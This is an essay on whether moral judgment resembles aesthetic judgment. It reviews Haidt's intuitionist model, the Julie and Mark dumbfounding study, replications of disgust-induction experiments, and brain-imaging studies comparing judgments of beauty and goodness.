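Cruelty and grace are both thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. This similarity doesn't show that moral judgment is a kind of aesthetic judgment, which would make cruelty an aesthetic quality with something added. Thick concepts are also found outside morality and aesthetics. "Gullible" and "open-minded", for example, apply to the way people form beliefs. An outsider might struggle to learn "gullible" from a list of examples if she didn't see why anyone would mind being deceived, but gullibility is not a form of ugliness. The similarity instead supports treating moral and aesthetic concepts as two kinds of evaluative concept among others.

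Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas suggest one way to understand the genus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* describes their proposal that "brutal" stands to "bad" as "red" stands to "coloured". "Red" says more exactly which colour a thing has, whereas "bachelor" adds a separate ingredient, "unmarried", to "man". "Brutal" and "garish" could then both be more exact ways of saying that something is bad. A defender of Herbart might welcome this model, since he would not have to name the extra feature that turns an aesthetic judgment into a moral one. But brutality would still not be a kind of garishness, just as red is not a kind of blue although both are colours.

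Cruelty and grace are both concepts that describe and evaluate at once. This gives some support to the claim about process, since recognising either seems to take sensitivity that people acquire from examples and correction. The support is modest, because people also learn purely descriptive concepts, such as horse, this way. And if Elstein and Hurka are right, someone who knows who was hurt and why can work out by reasoning much of the judgment that an act was cruel, but she has to see a dancer before she can judge the dancer graceful.

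## Experiments on disgust and on judgments people cannot explain

Psychologists can help answer whether people recognise cruelty by reasoning or by something more like seeing. In the late twentieth century, many who studied morality followed Lawrence Kohlberg, who gave people dilemmas and asked them to explain their answers. In the best known, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg thought that people make moral decisions by reasoning, and that feelings play a moral part only when thinking directs them. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, proposed instead that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people usually reason afterwards to justify them.

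### The social intuitionist model

Haidt defines a moral intuition as a moral judgment that appears suddenly, along with a feeling of good or bad, without the person being aware of weighing evidence or drawing a conclusion. He calls this process "akin to aesthetic judgment". He describes moral reasoning as conscious and effortful, but counts both as forms of cognition, so he is contrasting fast and slow thinking more than emotion and thought.

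His social intuitionist model has six links, which the guest at the office party can illustrate:

1. Intuitive judgment: she hears the joke about the stammer, and the verdict that it is cruel comes to her automatically.
2. Post hoc reasoning: she looks for arguments to support the verdict she has already reached.
3. Reasoned persuasion: she gives those arguments to her husband. If they change his mind, they do it by triggering a new intuition in him, perhaps by making him picture the colleague's face.
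4. Social persuasion: her husband comes to share the verdict simply because she holds it.
5. Reasoned judgment: she reasons her way to a verdict that overrides her first intuition. Haidt thinks this is rare and happens mainly when the intuition is weak and she has attention to spare.
6. Private reflection: while thinking about the case, perhaps by imagining herself in the joker's place, she sets off a second intuition that conflicts with the first. She then follows the stronger one, or uses a principle to choose between them.

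Haidt thinks the first four links account for most moral judgment, while rationalists concentrate on the last two. He thinks argument can still be useful, because two friends who argue can keep triggering new intuitions in each other. Sibley similarly described critics as people who point things out and make comparisons until the listener sees what they see.

Haidt offered the model as a plausible proposal, not an established fact. Much of his evidence came from other kinds of judgment, such as first impressions of strangers. He also meant the model only to describe how people judge, and he cited research showing that following moral intuitions can do serious damage in public policy.

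Since the model allows for all six links, Haidt and the rationalists disagree mainly about how often each one operates, which is hard to measure. For example, Elliot Turiel and colleagues found that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, and concluded that factual beliefs shape moral verdicts. Haidt replied that a gut feeling against abortion could just as well produce the belief about conception, and one cannot tell from a correlation which came first.

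### Haidt's exception for justification

Haidt compared morality with beauty more directly in an interview with the philosopher Tamler Sommers, *Jonathan Haidt* (2005). He said that people see things as beautiful or ugly all day without deliberating, and that moral judgment is "very much like aesthetic judgment". He goes back to this comparison when philosophers press him to clarify his view and he gets confused. He thinks the only difference is that "in our moral lives we do need to justify".

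Haidt therefore accepts the claim about process, rejects the claim about justification, and accepts a version of the claim about status. He says that some comedians really are funnier than others, but only because of the kind of creatures we are, and he thinks moral truths are like that. He uses Wiggins's distinction between truths that depend on human nature and truths that would bind any rational creature, and denies that there are moral truths of the second kind.

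Sommers objected that most people think a man who doesn't find a certain actress beautiful just has different taste, but that a man who says torture is fun is mistaken. Haidt answered that we can tolerate a lot of variety in aesthetic beliefs but not much in moral ones. His answer explains why people want moral justifications, but not what could count as a good one. When Sommers asked what makes it true that people in authority should take care of those below them, Haidt said he felt like a subject in one of his own experiments, and then said that nothing makes it true.

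Haidt's view of the status of moral judgments has an uncomfortable consequence. Sommers asked him about same-sex marriage in 1930s Alabama, where people felt much stronger repugnance towards it than in 2005. Haidt favoured legalising it in 2005, but he accepted that on his theory it would probably have been wrong in 1930s Alabama. Someone can accept his account of how people reach moral verdicts without accepting this conclusion. Hume also based morality on feeling, but his general point of view requires considering everyone an arrangement affects, including the couple who want to marry.

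Haidt compares moral reasoning to a press secretary, who defends the president's policy without needing to know the real reasons for it. If justification is no more than this, then having to justify a moral verdict only means having to argue for it well, and the man who loses his job over the joke could fairly ask for more. But a reason can be sound even if it didn't produce the verdict. A doctor may suspect appendicitis on a hunch and then order a scan, and the scan, rather than the hunch, justifies the operation. The guest could likewise use her reasons to test her first reaction, if she is willing to drop the verdict when they fail.

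### Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence for Haidt's model comes from a story about two siblings, Julie and Mark, who are travelling in France on summer vacation from college. One night, alone in a cabin, they decide to have sex. Julie is already on birth control pills, and Mark also uses a condom. They both enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer to each other. Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy gave people this story, among others, and asked whether what the characters did was wrong.

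Most people immediately said it was wrong, then looked for reasons. When they mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception, and when they said the siblings would be hurt, the interviewer pointed out that in the story they were not. Hardly anyone changed their verdict. Many ended up saying something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. Some people laughed nervously when they ran out of reasons, while others were, in Murphy's phrase, "comfortably dumbfounded". Haidt concluded that knowing an act is wrong and explaining why are separate processes.

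An earlier study had similar results. In 1993, Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive acts that seemed to harm nobody, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt but still usually called the acts wrong. Their answers about whether watching the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their answers about harm did.

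Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged the dumbfounding result in 2015. A reader may reasonably doubt the story's claim that siblings could have sex without damaging their relationship. Royzman's team asked participants what they believed, and many did not accept that the act was harmless. Others appealed to a rule against incest, which is also a reason. Once the researchers took both groups into account, hardly anyone was dumbfounded. An interviewer who rejects the worry about harm because the story rules it out may be dismissing a reason the participant still holds.

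Matthew Stanley, Siyuan Yin and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) raised a different objection, that an act can be wrong because it risks harm, even if nobody is hurt. For example, a man who drives home drunk and arrives safely has still taken a risk he shouldn't have taken. In their experiments, people who thought an act like Julie and Mark's was more likely to cause harm also judged it more harshly. Drawing attention to harms that could have happened but didn't made people's judgments harsher.

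Despite these objections, dumbfounding is probably real, but less common than Haidt's description suggests. When a team led by Cillian McHugh repeated the interviews in 2017, a minority of participants admitted that they had no reasons for their judgments.

Even a truly dumbfounded person may have judged for a reason. People can respond reliably to features they cannot list, as Hanson pointed out about recognising a friend's face. Native speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule. Dumbfounding is evidence that people don't know what produced their judgment, which could have been a feeling, a rule learned in childhood or a quick estimate of danger.

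The story is also unusual because Haidt wrote it so that the ordinary reasons would not apply, whereas the guest can easily say why the joke about the stammer was cruel. Haidt first drew his conclusion only about incest and other taboos that arouse strong feeling, then asked whether his model could cover the rest of morality. He also complained that Kohlberg's method, in which a stranger challenges every answer, makes people reason more than they normally would. Such challenges could also make people seem to have fewer reasons than they do.

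Dumbfounding does support Haidt's exception for justification. People who can't say why they like a tune are seldom embarrassed, but his participants expected to find moral reasons and were surprised when they couldn't. Dumbfounding also raises a practical worry for value learning, because if people often construct their reasons afterwards, the explanations annotators write next to their ratings may not describe what led to those ratings.

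### Three claims about disgust

Haidt thought people feel "a quick flash of revulsion" when they read about Julie and Mark. Disgust is convenient for experiments because people can feel it when nobody has done anything wrong, for example at the sight of faeces, maggots or rotting meat. Anger, by contrast, is usually a response to an offence, so it already involves a moral appraisal.

Disgust could be related to moral judgment in three ways that people often confuse. It could accompany a judgment, as when someone condemns a fraud and then feels sick about it. It could change the judgment, making the fraud seem worse than it otherwise would. Or it could be at least part of the judgment itself, so that being disgusted by the fraud is part of condemning it. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, add another causal possibility, that disgust alone could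 make people condemn an act they would otherwise consider innocent.

There is reasonable evidence that disgust accompanies some moral verdicts. In one experiment that Landy and Goodwin describe, people who had just read about a moral violation were more likely to complete the fragment REVOL_ING as "revolting" than as "revolving". They were also more likely to choose a cleaning product as a gift to take home. In another experiment, people who received an unfair offer in a bargaining game made the facial expression typical of disgust. But "disgusted" often means "angry" in ordinary English, and some psychologists think the facial expression is a deliberate signal of disapproval.

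*Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) combined 78 studies, with 10,617 participants in total, of whether moral violations arouse disgust. The average effect size was 0.55. This kind of effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, and researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Violations involving sex produced the largest effect, at 0.80. In the eight studies from Asian countries the average was only 0.19, which could easily be chance, so the link may depend partly on culture.

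None of this shows that disgust influences the verdict. A person may feel disgusted because she has already judged an act to be wrong.

### Hypnosis, smells and a bitter drink

To test whether disgust changes moral judgments, experimenters induce it in a way unrelated to the act being judged. In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people who were highly responsive to hypnosis and suggested that they would feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain harmless word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read short descriptions of moral transgressions, half of which contained the word. In two studies, they judged the same behaviour more harshly when the description included their trigger word.

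In 2008, Simone Schnall and colleagues tried to induce disgust without hypnosis, in experiments that Landy and Goodwin describe. In one, the researchers used a novelty "fart spray", and people who could smell it judged various transgressions more severely than people in fresh air. In others, participants filled in questionnaires at a filthy desk, wrote about a disgusting experience, or watched a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which an addict searches a foul public toilet for his drugs. These three methods made judgments harsher only among people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations.

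Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz (2011) found much larger effects than most studies of this kind. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, by Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, describes the experiment. Eskine's team had 57 people drink Swedish Bitters (a herbal digestive aid), berry punch or water while judging six cases, and analysed the answers of the 54 who had not guessed the purpose. The cases included a man who cooks and eats his dead dog, a politician who condemns corruption but takes bribes, and a student who removes library books without checking them out. Those who drank the bitters judged the acts much more harshly, with an effect size of 1.09 compared with water and 1.22 compared with punch.

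An effect that large from a bad taste would be remarkable. But with only about eighteen people in each group, the researchers could not have detected a much smaller one. If many teams run small experiments and journals publish mostly those that find an effect, the published effects will tend to be too large, even when the real effect is small or doesn't exist.

In a pilot for the 2008 experiments, people put their arms into a disgusting, gooey substance, and their verdicts didn't change. Schnall's team suggested that the goo was so obviously the source of their disgust that participants knew not to blame the acts they were judging for how they felt. Landy and Goodwin point out that a horrible drink is an equally obvious source, yet it produced one of the largest reported effects.

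### Larger samples

Schnall and other colleagues had also reported two experiments in which feeling clean made people judge more leniently. David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan repeated both in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* (2014). The original studies, with 40 and 43 participants, had found that cleanliness made verdicts milder by 0.60 and 0.85. The repeats, with 208 and 126 participants, found a difference of 0.01 in each.

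Schnall replied in *Clean Data* that many participants in the replications had already given the most severe ratings available, so feeling dirtier could not raise their ratings. This is a fair criticism of those two experiments, but later studies also failed to find an effect. Johnson, Wortman and colleagues tested disgust itself on 1,412 people in two samples (*The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, 2016) and found that it did not make moral verdicts harsher, even among people especially aware of their bodily states.

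Ghelfi and colleagues then repeated the bitter drink experiment in eleven studies at eight universities in the United States and Europe, with 1,137 participants. Participants found the bitters disgusting, as intended, rating them 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.4 for water. Their average wrongness rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 70.7 after bitters, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet drink. The effect size for bitters was 0.10 compared with water and −0.05 compared with the sweet drink, and neither differed reliably from zero. The average ratings also leave some room at the top of the scale, so a ceiling effect is a less likely explanation here.

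Participants who had guessed part of the hypothesis could have hidden a real effect, so the researchers also analysed those who suspected nothing. This group did judge slightly more harshly after bitters than after water, with average ratings of 72.4 and 67.9. But their average after fruit punch, the sweet drink, was 72.2, so disgust can't explain the difference. Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that drinking anything with a flavour might be responsible.

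Landy and Goodwin had already gathered every experiment they could find, published or not, in which researchers induced disgust and then asked for moral judgments. They found 51 studies with 5,102 participants. Across the 50 that tested whether disgust makes moral judgments harsher, the average effect was 0.11. It was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03, or practically zero, in the unpublished ones.

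They then corrected the published results for missing studies. Small studies are less precise than large ones, so their effects should scatter evenly above and below the average. If small studies with low effects are missing, researchers probably didn't publish them. The trim-and-fill procedure estimates how many studies are missing and adds them back. It added ten, and the average effect fell to −0.01. The correction assumes a reason why the small studies scatter unevenly, so it can't prove that the effect is zero. But the corrected result is consistent with the unpublished studies, which didn't need this correction.

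Even an effect of 0.11 would explain only about 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's verdicts. A two-group experiment would need roughly 1,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Landy and Goodwin also think 0.11 may be too high, because many of the methods could arouse moral disapproval as well as disgust. Someone working at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and someone watching the *Trainspotting* scene may disapprove of the addict.

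In their analysis, tastes and smells had larger effects than pictures or memories, which encouraged some psychologists to think the bitter drink had worked for a special reason. Ghelfi and colleagues' results are strong evidence against that idea.

The newer analysis by Salvo and colleagues found a much larger average effect of disgust on moral judgments and attitudes, 0.40 across 101 studies with 18,180 participants. But 49 of those studies only measured correlations, many of them between moral views and how easily people are disgusted in general. For disgust that people felt at the time, the average was 0.30. Salvo and colleagues included only published work, although Landy and Goodwin had found almost no effect in the unpublished studies. The newer analysis's list of studies does not include the two large samples from 2016 or the eleven repeats of the bitter drink experiment.

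Some of their more detailed results fit the sceptical view well. A dirty room had an average effect of 0.05, and disgust with no particular target had an effect of −0.03 on judgments of other people. The effect was much larger, 0.68, when other people were the target of both the disgust and the moral judgment. In those studies, participants may already have disapproved of the person who disgusted them.

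The evidence for the stronger claim, that disgust can make an innocent act seem wrong, is weak. Landy and Goodwin found an average effect of 0.21 across 13 sets of results. Published studies averaged 0.33, while unpublished ones averaged 0.14, which was not reliably different from zero.

### People who are easily disgusted

People who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgments. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) combined results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between the two tendencies. Differences in how easily people are disgusted therefore account for only about 5 per cent of the variation between people in how harshly they judge.

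This does not prove that feeling disgusted makes people condemn things. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* warns against inferring the effect of a passing feeling from a lasting difference between people. Landy and Goodwin also note that the influence might run the other way. People often meet disgusting things because somebody has broken a rule, for example by not cleaning up after a dog, so a strict person may notice more of them.

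In four studies reported in *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* (2019), Justin Landy and Jared Piazza found that people who were easily disgusted also gave more extreme evaluations of things that had nothing to do with norms, and that people who were sensitive to many other feelings also made harsher moral judgments. A simpler explanation is that some people may just react strongly to most things. The results modestly support the idea that moral judgment shares something with other kinds of evaluation, but they don't give disgust a special role.

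### Feelings about the act itself

If moral condemnation consisted of disgust, increasing the disgust should increase the condemnation, unless people discounted the added disgust. The large experiments show little sign of such an increase. Disgust also doesn't seem necessary for moral condemnation, since people can condemn tax fraud without feeling sick, or sufficient for it, since they can feel sick while changing a baby's nappy without condemning anyone.

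Royzman, Geoffrey Goodwin and Leeman tested the role of disgust more directly in a 2011 study. They described situations in which someone had to commit incest to prevent serious harm to another person. People's verdicts depended mostly on which choice they believed would cause less harm, rather than on whether they felt more disgust or more sympathy. Similarly, when people judged a dinner guest who spat into a napkin, their beliefs about whether anyone was negatively affected predicted their verdicts better than their disgust did.

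These results weaken the case for disgust more than the case for sentimentalism as a whole. Landy and Goodwin allow that anger, sympathy or a milder sort of disapproval could influence moral judgment even if disgust does not. Hume may also be right that a judgment about harm can move someone only if she cares about harm. The results threaten Haidt's model even less, because his intuitions are quick judgments that may or may not include a strong emotion.

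Nearly all the experiments tested a feeling that came from something other than the act being judged. A gallery visitor who smells blocked drains may think no less of the paintings, but her opinion of them could still depend on feeling. She might be good at telling one source of displeasure from another. Hume expected this of a sound judge, who doesn't trust his palate when he has a fever. If a bad smell had strongly affected moral verdicts, that would have shown that people confuse these sources. Its small effect leaves open whether the guest's revulsion at the joke itself helps produce her verdict that the joke is cruel.

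### Disgust and ugliness

The disgust experiments could support a comparison with aesthetic judgment only if disgust is an aesthetic response, which is doubtful. In one of psychologists' two main theories, disgust developed from the reflex that makes babies and rats reject bitter substances, which are often poisonous. In the other, it evolved to keep people away from disease. In both, disgust first protected the body and only later spread to moral offences.

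Disgust at a bitter drink resembles a mere dislike, since a person who shudders at Swedish Bitters doesn't think that everyone else ought to shudder too. Also, many ugly things disgust nobody, such as stained concrete, clumsy sentences and badly proportioned chairs.

Kant thought that disgust prevents aesthetic pleasure. Art can describe disease or the devastation of war beautifully, he argued, but not something that disgusts us, because the disgusting object seems to force itself on us and we recoil as we would from the real thing. In *Savoring Disgust* (2011), the philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer argues instead that disgust can be part of what people appreciate in a work of art. The toilet scene in *Trainspotting* seems to support her, since a viewer can feel sick and still admire how the director filmed it. But in that case the viewer's disgust is separate from her aesthetic verdict, since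 she is repelled by the scene and still judges it to be good.

A better experiment would vary beauty or ugliness without arousing disgust and test whether moral verdicts changed. Haidt cites a finding of this kind from 1972, when Karen Dion, Ellen Berscheid and Elaine Walster found that people expect physically attractive strangers to have better characters than unattractive ones. Something close to an aesthetic verdict does seem to affect a moral one here, but the moral verdict is a guess about someone whose conduct nobody has described. A guest who finds the joker handsome might still easily see that his joke was cruel.

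## Brain imaging of moral and aesthetic judgment

People may expect attractive strangers to have better characters because the brain judges looks and conduct partly in the same way. Neuroscientists have tested this idea with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. Active brain tissue draws in more oxygen-rich blood, so comparing scans from two tasks shows roughly which regions were more active in one than in the other. Jacobsen et al. (2006) found an early hint of a link when they scanned people judging the beauty of abstract patterns. The regions involved partly overlapped with the network that people use to evaluate social and moral cues.

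### Faces and acts

Tsukiura and Cabeza (2011), in *Shared brain activity for aesthetic and moral judgments*, scanned people while they rated the attractiveness of faces and the goodness of hypothetical actions. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eye sockets near the midline of the brain, rose with both ratings. Activity in the insula, a fold of tissue beneath the side surface of the brain, rose as both ratings fell. Within each region, the responses to faces and to actions were strongly correlated.

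Two later studies also found the orbitofrontal overlap. In *Is moral beauty different from facial beauty?* (2014), the overlap appeared when people judged the beauty of faces and of scenes showing moral acts, compared with when they judged the gender of the people in the same pictures. In *The neural correlates of integrated aesthetics between moral and facial beauty* (2019), Luo, Yu and colleagues showed 21 women photographs of men, each randomly paired with a sentence about something the man had done, such as saving a drowning child or betraying his friends for money. The women gave each man one rating for overall beauty. The medial orbitofrontal cortex was more active for handsome faces than for ugly ones, and for admirable acts than for shameful ones.

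The insula result did not hold up as well. Luo and colleagues found no region that responded to both ugly faces and ugly acts. In a further analysis, the insula was most active when the face and the act were both ugly. They concluded that beauty and ugliness depend on two separate systems, but this needs a fresh test because they ran the further analysis only after the planned one found no overlap. The study is also limited as evidence about moral judgment, because the women judged even the betrayals by how beautiful or ugly they were.

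### Reverse inference

The orbitofrontal cortex is active both when people judge beauty and when they judge conduct. Concluding from this overlap that judging conduct involves an aesthetic response is a reverse inference, an argument from brain activity back to a mental process. Such an inference is strong only if the region is seldom active without that process.

Luo and colleagues note that the medial orbitofrontal cortex responds to delicious food, pleasant smells, harmonious music and money as well as works of art. Since food and art can both activate the region without food being a kind of art, shared activity there doesn't show that moral judgment is a kind of aesthetic judgment. The brain may have a general system for registering how good things are. A person choosing between a sandwich and a concert ticket has to compare them, and neuroscientists often suggest that the brain uses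 a "common currency" of value to do it. Such a system would produce the overlap in responses to faces and acts even if moral and aesthetic judgment had nothing else in common.

Bayes' rule shows how little the overlap may be worth:

odds after seeing the activity = odds before × (chance of the activity if the task involves an aesthetic response ÷ chance of the activity if it does not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the region is active in 80 per cent of tasks that involve an aesthetic response and in 60 per cent of other tasks in which people evaluate something. Someone who started with even odds that moral judgment involves an aesthetic response should move to odds of 4 to 3, or about 57 per cent, after a scan shows the region active during moral judgment. If the region were active in only 5 per cent of the other tasks, the same scan would raise the odds to 16 to 1.

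Wang, Simmank and colleagues (2020), in *Aesthetics as a common denominator for moral and commercial judgments*, found a core of brain activity in aesthetic judgments, and the same core with additional activity in moral and commercial judgments. They proposed that aesthetic evaluation is a basic mechanism implicit in the other two, which is close to Herbart's thesis. But if deciding about a purchase uses the same core as deciding about a kindness, the core probably reflects evaluation in general, and aesthetic judgment may just be the task that requires the least activity beyond it.

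Pegors, Kable and colleagues (2015) asked whether a common signal of value extends beyond buying and selling to judgments of beauty. They scanned people who were rating the attractiveness of faces and places, and found overlapping activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that often responds to rewards. Faces and places have little in common visually, so the overlap also fits a general system for judging value.

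### Two questions about the same picture

Many of these studies used different materials for the two kinds of judgment. In one, people judged pencil drawings morally and photographs aesthetically, so any difference in brain activity might have come from the difference between drawings and photographs. Heinzelmann, Weber and Tobler (2020), in *Aesthetics and morality judgments share cortical neuroarchitecture*, avoided this problem by using the same 24 artistic images throughout. They scanned 30 people and analysed data from 27.

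Each person rated the action depicted in every image for moral goodness and speed, and the artwork itself for beauty and age. The researchers subtracted brain activity during the speed question from activity during the moral question to remove whatever came from merely thinking about an action. They likewise subtracted activity during the age question from activity during the beauty question.

After these subtractions, moral and aesthetic judgments still both activated several regions at the front of the brain, including the medial prefrontal cortex, which lies along the midline. The temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear, was more active for moral judgments, and part of the visual cortex was more active for aesthetic ones. Without the questions about speed and age, the researchers would have reported many more differences.

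Two tasks can use the same brain region in different ways. UC Santa Barbara describes a study by Frederic Hopp and colleagues in which judgments about many kinds of moral issue involved shared regions, yet a computer program could identify from the activity which kind of issue a person was judging. Heinzelmann and colleagues therefore also looked at fine patterns of activity. They trained a program to distinguish high moral ratings from low ones and tested it on beauty ratings, then did the reverse. The program did better than chance in the medial prefrontal cortex.

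This is better evidence than overlap, because something in the pattern that separates good acts from bad ones also separates beautiful pictures from ugly ones. The evidence would be weaker if the beautiful pictures tended to show the good acts, since the program might then have recognised the pictures. The researchers found no reliable correlation between the two ratings, but the correlation they measured was 0.33, and with only 24 images they could not rule out a moderate link.

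The researchers thought the results both supported and challenged sentimentalism, which predicts common activity but not the specific activity they also found. The common activity might instead arise because goodness and beauty are both values, unlike speed and age. Theriault, Waytz and colleagues (2017) suggest that a similar overlap, between moral claims and preferences, occurs because both make people think about minds.

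Heinzelmann's team did not find shared activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where earlier studies had located the common currency. This result fits a general value system less well. They suggest the reason is that judging a picture brings little benefit to the judge, whereas money does. The shared process could also be narrower than valuation in general, but they could not test this because they asked no questions about money or food.

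### Adding prices to the test

A better experiment would have the same people judge prices as well as acts and pictures. They would decide, for example, whether a pack of batteries is a bargain or overpriced. The goods would have to be plain, because the price of a vase might depend on its beauty. The researchers would train a program to tell good acts from bad ones, then test it on both the pictures and the prices.

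If moral and aesthetic judgments share only a general value system, the program should be able to distinguish beautiful pictures from ugly ones and bargains from rip-offs. If they share something more specific, it should succeed only with the pictures. If they have no evaluative process in common, it should fail at both tasks.

A failure to transfer to prices could also mean that the price data were too noisy. To rule this out, the researchers would need to show that a program trained on prices can recognise bargains from activity in the same region. They would also need to show that transfer to beauty was reliably better than transfer to prices, which is a stricter test than showing that only transfer to beauty beat chance. Testing food would also be useful. If the pattern transferred to beauty but not to tasty dishes, that would suggest moral judgment has more in common with judging beauty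 than with simply liking something.

Heinzelmann and colleagues have in effect carried out the first half of this experiment. Even if the second half went as a defender of Herbart hoped, it would not show that moral judgment is a kind of aesthetic judgment. Transfer works in both directions, so the result would be equally good evidence that aesthetic judgment is a kind of moral judgment.

### Good deeds and beautiful deeds

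Another approach is to ask people two questions about the same sort of act. China Central Television once named a doctor who treated orphans for free "one of the most beautiful doctors in China", referring to the doctor's conduct rather than looks. Cheng, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Neural underpinnings of morality judgment and moral aesthetic judgment*, asked whether calling conduct beautiful in this sense differs from calling it good. They scanned 22 women as they looked at drawings of men behaving well or badly, for example helping an old man across the road or beating one. The women rated how good or bad the behaviour was in half of the drawings, and how beautiful or ugly it was in the other half.

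The main analysis found no region shared by both tasks. Goodness ratings correlated with activity in areas that the researchers associate with working out what someone is doing, while beauty ratings correlated with activity in areas they associate with working out why, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction. The medial orbitofrontal cortex responded about as strongly to moral ugliness as to moral beauty, unlike in Tsukiura and Cabeza's study.

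A study this small can easily miss a shared region, and a closer look at the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, which lies further from the midline, suggested that this one did. The area was more active for good acts than bad ones, and for beautiful acts than ugly ones. The same research group had earlier found activity there when people rated only good deeds, whether for goodness or for beauty.

Heinzelmann and colleagues found more activity in the temporoparietal junction for moral judgments than for aesthetic ones, while Cheng and colleagues found the reverse. The most likely explanation for this apparent contradiction is that the region helps people think about intentions. Heinzelmann's aesthetic question was about a picture, but Cheng's was about a man's character. *Rapid rTPJ-driven cortical interactions encode malicious intentions during implicit moral evaluation* supports this explanation.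 The researchers applied a magnetic pulse to the right temporoparietal junction while 66 adults watched video clips, and the pulse produced a stronger early response at the front of the brain during clips of deliberate harm than during clips of accidental harm. If this explanation is right, activity in the region is better evidence of what people are judging than of whether their judgment is moral or aesthetic.

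### Handsome benefactors and enemy posters

Moral and aesthetic judgments might also influence each other. Cui, Cheng and colleagues showed 22 people drawings of good deeds done by characters with attractive or unattractive faces (*Different influences of facial attractiveness on judgments of moral beauty*, 2019). Ratings of moral beauty averaged 5.98 for attractive characters and 5.77 for unattractive ones. Ratings of moral goodness averaged 5.84 and 5.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

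Scalp electrodes recorded a matching pattern. When people judged moral beauty, unattractive faces produced larger brain responses than attractive ones about 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared and again between 400 and 900 milliseconds. Facial attractiveness made no reliable difference when they judged goodness.

This counts modestly against the claim about process, since people seem able to judge what a man did without being influenced by his looks, at least when the question is about goodness. But the difference in how looks affected the two ratings was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). The drawings also showed only good deeds, so we can't tell from this study whether a handsome face would soften the guest's verdict on the joke.

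Scans can show only that brain activity accompanies a judgment. In *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex mediates the interaction between moral and aesthetic valuation*, Ferrari, Nadal and colleagues (2017) interfered with the activity by applying magnetic pulses through the scalp. Participants normally judged a face more trustworthy when it followed something aesthetically positive than when it followed something aesthetically negative. Pulses over the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the upper part of the prefrontal cortex near the midline, removed this effect, while pulses over two other places did not. A second experiment confirmed the result. The region therefore seems to help an aesthetic impression influence a judgment of character. This is compatible with moral and aesthetic judgment being separate but connected processes. As with the attractive strangers, participants were also only guessing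 at character.

If influence runs in the other direction, moral or political disapproval should make things look worse. In *Partisan aesthetics*, a study without brain scans, Özmen and Hayn-Leichsenring (2026) had 135 people rate the beauty of German and Allied propaganda posters from the Second World War on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person rated 20 posters after seeing each for half a second, then rated them again with as much time as they liked. On the second viewing, ratings of the German posters fell by 6.5 points on average, while ratings of the Allied posters hardly changed.

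Left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants gave similar ratings after half a second, but their ratings differed once they had time to take in the content. In the simple averages, only left-wing participants reliably marked down the German posters. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between posters and between people, ratings dropped in all three groups, by about 10 points on the left, 8 in the centre and 7 on the right.

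These results fit Hume's view that a reader's moral response to a poem becomes part of her feeling about the poem. But nobody asked the participants for a moral judgment, and political loyalty isn't the same as morality. Some participants may also have liked the look of a Nazi poster as much as before but felt they shouldn't call it beautiful.

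## What people say about the objectivity of morals and taste

Anyone who liked the look of a Nazi poster but refused to call it beautiful was treating a judgment of beauty as something a person can get wrong, or at least has to answer for. Psychologists and philosophers have studied how common this attitude is, and whether people treat moral judgments the same way, by asking them what it means when two people disagree.

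### Four kinds of statement

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton students 26 statements of four kinds: plain facts (Boston is further north than Los Angeles), moral claims (robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is bad), social conventions (wearing pyjamas to a seminar is wrong) and judgments of taste (Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton). The students rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 6 and said whether it was true, false, or an opinion or attitude.

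The researchers then picked five statements the student felt strongly about, two of them moral, and said that an earlier participant had disagreed. The student could reply that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was, that the student might be the mistaken one, or something else. Goodwin and Darley combined the two answers into a score, giving 3 to a student who called a statement true or false and thought that one side had to be mistaken, 1 to a student who called it an opinion and thought that neither side had to be, and 2 for mixed answers. In a second experiment, 76 students said whether there could be a correct answer instead of choosing between true, false and opinion.

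| Kind of statement | Called true, not an opinion (first experiment) | Correct answer possible (second experiment) | Score, first experiment | Score, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 84% | 89% | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Morality | 37% | 53% | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Convention | 55% | 64% | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 7% | 17% | 1.34 | 1.43 |

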